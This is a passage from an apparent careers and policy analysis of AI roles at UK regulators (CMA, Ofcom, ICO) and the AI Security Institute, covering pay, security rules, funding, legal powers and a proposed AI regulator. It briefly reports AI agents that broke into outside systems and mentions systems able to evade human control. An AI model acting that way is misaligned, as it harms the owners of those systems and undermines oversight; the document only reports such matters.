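Officials from elsewhere in government can join on loan. The CMA took in 41 people this way in 2025–26, and 29 of them were at Grade 7, which suggests it mostly borrows experienced specialists. It also offers short appointments to people from business who want to try public service. The ICO's AI fellowship gave a researcher a similar trial, but the ICO may no longer offer one. People usually work on DRCF projects through a job at a member regulator. The ICO's group managers, for example, work with the other three regulators through the forum.

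Many of the AI posts are temporary. One of the ICO's two AI adviser jobs and the job of running its digital firms team both end in March 2027. Candidates may want to ask whether the ICO expects to extend contracts like these.

### Conditions to check before accepting

CMA staff are civil servants, because the CMA is a non-ministerial government department. Ofcom and the ICO are separate public bodies, and their staff are not civil servants. The ICO's adverts can confuse candidates about this, because they offer the civil service pension and the advert for Head of AI included standard civil service wording. The adverts for the AI adviser and the group managers, however, said that the Civil Service Commission did not regulate the posts.

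The CMA and the ICO mostly restrict jobs to UK, Irish and Commonwealth citizens, EU citizens with settled or pre-settled status, and a few other groups. Commonwealth citizens must already have the right to work in the UK. Ofcom may be a better option for other foreign nationals. Its two technology adverts listed no nationality rule. It is also a licensed visa sponsor, according to a job site's copy of its *Senior Technologist* advert, though it decides whom to sponsor. AISI says it can hire almost any nationality for technical roles, but one of its 2026 recruitment rounds offered no visa sponsorship.

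New staff at the CMA and the ICO must pass a criminal record check and the government's baseline security checks. The ICO's Head of AI also needs Security Check clearance. That clearance usually requires at least two years of recent UK residence, according to the AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*.

Rules on outside interests could matter a lot to someone joining from a technology company. Civil servants, including those at the CMA, must declare shareholdings that their work could affect, and need clearance before they speak or write publicly about official business. Some also need permission for jobs they take within two years of leaving. The CMA has good reason to be strict about shares because its decisions can move share prices. Ofcom and the ICO set their own rules. Anyone who holds stock from a former employer, writes a blog about AI policy or hopes to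 join an AI developer later should ask for the written policies before accepting an offer.

### Where people go next

Little public information exists about where AI staff go after leaving a regulator, so claims that the work leads easily to a job at an AI company deserve some caution. Staff don't seem to leave the CMA quickly. Turnover among its permanent staff was 9.6% in 2025–26, excluding those who took voluntary exit.

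Moving between regulators can lead to a senior post. Karen Croxson was deputy chief economist at the Financial Conduct Authority before she joined the CMA in September 2023. Seven months later she became the CMA's first Chief Data, Technology and Insight Officer, in charge of its work on AI. Her background was in economics, which suggests that people can lead technical staff without having had an engineering career. The ICO's fellow held a research post there for a limited period and left colleagues an audit framework and guidance to use.

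Working at a regulator can also be a route into the AI Security Institute (AISI). Its *Research Engineer, AISI* role was open in April 2026 to civil servants on loan and to staff of accredited public bodies on secondment. A CMA engineer could therefore apply without resigning, but needed the CMA's agreement first. Vacancies are not guaranteed, though, and in November 2026 AISI had no technical roles open.

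## Is the route neglected, and how much influence does it give?

People who call this route neglected may mean that the government underfunds it, that careers advisers ignore it, or that too few qualified people apply. The first two could be true even if dozens of good candidates compete for every post.

### Funding

In February 2024 the Conservative government announced £10 million to help regulators build AI skills, whereas the taskforce that became AISI had started a year earlier with £100 million. Recent announcements follow the same pattern. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised AISI another £120 million in October. The other items on its AI security spending list were £165 million for biosecurity, £70 million for a centre that finds cyber vulnerabilities and £60 million for cyber defence, with nothing for the CMA, Ofcom or the ICO.

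The £10 million was also spread thinly. In 2024 the government identified 13 regulators that should plan for AI, according to Holmes's *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now*. An equal split would have given each about £770,000, enough to employ eight or nine specialists for one year.

However, these announcements cover only new money. Ofcom's 60 or so AI and machine learning experts would cost about £3.6 million a year in salaries alone if they earned the average for a Senior Associate. Ofcom and the ICO are funded mostly by fees from companies and other organisations, so a Budget package is a poor guide to what they can afford. The CMA depends on Treasury funding and has been reducing its staff.

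Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reported on the February 2026 hearing at which three regulators gave evidence. The complaint in the headline came from the Equality and Human Rights Commission, whose budget had been frozen at £17.1 million since 2012. Breeze, however, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the pace of AI was a challenge Ofcom was "resourced to meet", and Malcolm said the ICO could always do more with more resources but worked within the budget it had. Officials may be reluctant to tell Parliament that their organisation cannot cope, but the evidence of stretched resources is still much stronger for the CMA than for Ofcom or the ICO.

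A regulator that is severely short of money does not necessarily gain capacity from one more applicant. If it can pay for five AI advisers and twelve suitable people apply, it will still have five advisers after a thirteenth applies. The most the thirteenth can add is the difference between their work and that of the person they displace. Budget cuts make this worse by reducing the number of vacancies. Persuading the Treasury to fund an extra post would help more than competing for an existing one.

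The exception is when a regulator's budget keeps its salaries so far below AISI's that nobody suitable applies. The post then stays empty, so a good applicant who took it would add a whole person's work.

### Careers advice and applicants

The claim that careers advice overlooks these regulators is only an impression, because there seems to be no published count of how often careers guides for people worried about AI mention them. Anyone could make one in an afternoon by counting mentions of the CMA, Ofcom, the ICO and AISI in current guides and on job boards, such as the one run by the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

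A low count would also be hard to interpret. A guide may omit Ofcom because its writers considered it and decided that other jobs do more good. A job board may list no ICO posts because the ICO has no suitable vacancies that month. Most of a regulator's applicants probably never read such guides, since lawyers, economists and civil servants have their own ways of finding jobs.

The number of qualified applicants matters most, but the regulators don't routinely publish it. The indirect evidence is mixed. The ICO sometimes closes adverts early because many people have applied, and the CMA keeps reserve lists, which means it sometimes finds more good candidates than it has posts. But AISI pays people who can build and test machine learning systems far more than the CMA does. Most likely, there are plenty of competent candidates for general policy jobs and a shortage of people with deep technical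 skill.

Candidates can check whether a particular post is neglected by asking the recruiting manager if the regulator has advertised it before without filling it. They can also make a freedom of information request for how many people applied and how many met the required standard. A post that the regulator has had to advertise twice is much better evidence of neglect than a small budget.

### A rough way to estimate influence

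Leverage can be broken down into three factors:

- the chance that having this person in the post, instead of the next-best candidate, changes a decision
- how much of a harm the changed decision prevents, through its effect on companies
- how important that harm is

Multiplying them gives the expected benefit. The example below compares two tasks that an ICO policy adviser might work on for a year. **All the numbers are invented.**

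| | Clearer notices about training data | Safeguards on AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of changing the decision | 10% | 5% |
| Share of the harm prevented | 20% | 2% |
| Importance of the harm, in points | 10 | 1,000 |
| **Expected benefit, in points** | **0.2** | **1** |

The adviser has a better chance of improving the notices, and companies would find that change easier to make. Before importance is counted, these advantages together make the notices 20 times as promising. But the example treats the harm from agents as 100 times as important, so the work on agents comes out five times better. Someone who thought the harm from agents was less than 20 times as important should choose the notices.

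Importance also tends to affect real comparisons the most, because people's estimates of it differ so widely. One person may think AI could kill millions of people, while another finds that fanciful and worries about biased hiring software. Their estimates of an adviser's chance of winning an argument will rarely differ as much.

Even a large harm counts for nothing in this calculation if the regulator cannot act on it. If data protection law gave the ICO no grounds to demand safeguards on AI agents, the share of harm prevented would be zero, and so would the benefit. The main dispute about this route is therefore how far the regulators can reduce the most serious harms with the powers they have.

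### Legal force and its limits

The best argument for working at a regulator is that companies have to answer its questions, whereas AISI relies on their goodwill. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. As an example of companies controlling what outsiders learn, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, told the Prime Minister that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (Byrne's transcript, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026).

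The AI minister made a similar case for enforcement in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He recalled that early laws protecting children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 it appointed inspectors, at first just four for thousands of mills. Narayan also praised AISI's more than 100 technical experts, who have the expertise he was describing but lack inspectors' powers.

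The regulators do have such powers, but only for the purposes in their statutes, which barely cover loss of control or catastrophic misuse. *Guardrails for growth* identified ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, including the lack of controls on training and on developers' internal use of models before release, the lack of mandatory incident reporting, and the lack of a power to stop deployment. Someone at the ICO or Ofcom could do little about a dangerous system that an American developer had not yet released.

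Most of the responsibility for dealing with serious AI-enabled attacks also lies outside the three regulators. Burnham told the Liaison Committee that after attackers used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions in late November, he ordered an investigation and reviews by the department and across government (*Evidence from the Prime Minister*, 2026). None of the steps he listed fell to the CMA, Ofcom or the ICO.

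Supporters of the route can reply that the regulators' remits are growing towards these risks. The ICO has already questioned developers about agents that broke into outside systems, and Ofcom expects to oversee the security of data centres. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told MPs that the government was considering how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could better protect essential services from emerging threats. This is a good reply on cyber attacks but a poor one on loss of control, since none of these changes would let a regulator inspect a model for dangerous capabilities before its release.

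The objection matters much less to someone whose main concern is the harm AI already does. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission, told the February hearing about a government attempt to find parents who had left the country but were still claiming child benefit. In 63% of the cases, the parents had not left permanently. The ICO's remit fits harms like this well because they involve decisions based on personal data.

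### Can one official change what companies do?

Small teams at the regulators draft guidance and codes that very large companies have to take into account. An adviser who spots that a proposed safeguard won't work, or finds one that would, can affect every developer the guidance or code covers, which is possible in few jobs outside government.

Advisers work in a hierarchy. Several layers of managers, lawyers and economists may rewrite their proposals, and ministers and Parliament must clear some codes. This is a reason to think an adviser is unlikely to change a decision, though it is still possible. But senior officials cannot check every technical claim, so they depend on whoever explains the options to them. That probably gives a specialist with rare skills more influence than their grade suggests, and a generalist less.

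Timing reduces the effect further. Regulators mostly act after release, and their formal cases are slow, as the Grok and Microsoft cases show. Someone on a two-year contract may leave before the case they worked on ends.

The regulators use early talks to get round this, and the talks worked quickly with Meta's Muse. In their November letter, discussed in *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026), the four DRCF members urged firms to talk to regulators "early and openly" before launching AI agents, and complained that firms had not consistently done so. A regulator with no right to approve products can only ask for these talks, so whether companies agree depends on whether they expect trouble later if they ignore the request.

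The UK's size is another limit, as it accounts for only about 3% of the world economy. The three regulators' laws can still apply to foreign companies that serve people in the UK, and the ICO's supervision covered the Chinese company DeepSeek as well as the big American developers. *Guardrails for growth* is therefore too sweeping when it says that the US and Chinese firms developing most of the leading models are beyond the UK's jurisdiction.

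The fines can be large too, because the maximum depends on worldwide turnover. A 10% fine could in theory cost a company that earns 3% of its revenue in the UK more than three years of its UK sales. But a company facing an expensive demand could delay a product in the UK or withdraw it. The UK is more likely to win changes that are cheap, or that a company would want to make everywhere anyway. It has the least power over models that anyone can download and run, because nobody can recall the copies.

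### Pressure to favour growth

In January 2025 ministers replaced the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with an interim chair, Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon UK. They wanted someone who shared the government's focus on growth. Ministers unhappy with a regulator's direction can therefore change its leadership without changing the law.

The growth duty, which has applied to Ofcom since 2024, adds formal pressure by requiring a regulator to have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth. Malcolm was asked at the February hearing how the ICO would balance growth with protection. He said the two did not need to be in tension, citing the ICO's advice to start-ups and its sandbox. His answer holds when a company wants help to comply, but it doesn't settle what the ICO should do when a useful product depends on a practice that may be unlawful.

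It is hard to tell how much the pressure has changed decisions on AI. The CMA dropped its review of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI less than two months after Gurr's appointment, but it gave a legal reason, and it had already declined to pursue cases on other AI partnerships under Bokkerink. Later in 2025 it designated Google's search service under the SMS regime. A regulator that must consider growth still has its other duties, and a company that breaks the law is still liable.

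Political pressure can also favour enforcement. In his October speech Narayan boasted of standing up to "the richest man in the world", apparently a reference to Elon Musk and Grok. Ministers will probably support a regulator most readily when voters can see the harm, as they could with undressed images of children. An official working on cloud contracts or training data will probably get less help.

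### Would a dedicated AI regulator change the case?

The largest uncertainty is whether Parliament will create a new AI regulator. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for one on 14 September 2026, after more than 70 written submissions and ten evidence sessions. According to the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), existing law applies mainly when someone deploys an AI system. This puts the responsibility on users, although the developer is often better placed to prevent harm.

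The committee wants an AI Bill that would:

- set up a single, independent AI oversight body to monitor harms, take up people's concerns, write codes and punish wrongdoing
- require prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights
- make companies throughout the supply chain check for risks, with duties that depend on their role
- ban some uses outright, after a public consultation on the details

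The ban would go well beyond what the current regulators enforce. Rijo (2026) reported in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that it would cover the development of very powerful systems that risk causing widespread and very serious harm, including those able to evade human control. The government had still not replied by 1 December.

Supporters of a new body argue that responsibility is too scattered. Holmes, a member of the House of Lords, thinks many regulators without AI expertise amount in practice to "no competent regulator at all". Computer Weekly reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, found in 2023 that recruitment, education, policing and parts of central government had no regulator with clear overall oversight of AI. Open Rights Group also wants a watchdog that can block deployments, according to MLex's *UK urged to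 create independent AI watchdog by privacy campaign group* (2026).

In an older review, the Committee on Standards in Public Life opposed a new AI regulator because it would inevitably overlap with existing ones. The committee preferred a central body that would advise them and look for gaps (Legal Futures, *Standards committee backs AI "regulatory assurance body"*). In July 2025 Lord Vallance defended the government's view that expert regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (*Artificial Intelligence: Regulation*). A former Conservative minister made a similar case in a Lords debate in June, arguing that regulators must weigh the risks against growth and innovation (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

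Much of this disagreement is about what kind of thing AI is. At the February hearing, Baroness Chakrabarti compared it to medicines, which nobody would leave without a specialist regulator. Breeze replied that AI might be more like electricity, a general technology that the state regulates mainly through its uses. He called the question a live debate and said that any coordinating body should leave Ofcom the matters it understands. Stephenson wanted the government to fund existing regulators properly first. All of them have an interest in keeping their remits, but Breeze's comparison is useful. The risks of a bank's credit-scoring tool come from how it is used, and the financial regulator knows more about that than a new body would. But a model that could help someone build a weapon is dangerous before any company deploys it, so a regulator that waits for companies in its sector to use the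 model will act too late.

That suggests adding a regulator for the most powerful models while leaving other AI regulation where it is. Policy groups disagree about whether AISI should take that job. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants to give it enforcement powers and says the government has already promised to make it a statutory body. But according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, the promise was to strengthen AISI's voluntary work with developers, which would not make it a regulator. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right* argues that AISI should remain a technical body without regulatory powers. One reason to agree is that developers may be less open with an organisation that can fine them.

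For someone choosing a job now, a future AI law is a speculative reason to value regulatory experience. Parliament gave online safety to Ofcom instead of creating a new regulator, and it could do the same with parts of an AI law. A new regulator would need people who had run investigations and defended decisions in court. It would also need people who can test advanced models, a skill better learned at AISI.

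Regulators could wait years for the power to enforce an AI law. The government published its online harms white paper in April 2019, the Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, and Ofcom could not enforce the first main safety duties until March 2025. Ministers may move faster on AI if there is a serious incident, but they have not yet published a bill. A candidate who would take the job only to enforce a future AI law runs the risk that Parliament never passes one, or chooses another body to enforce it.
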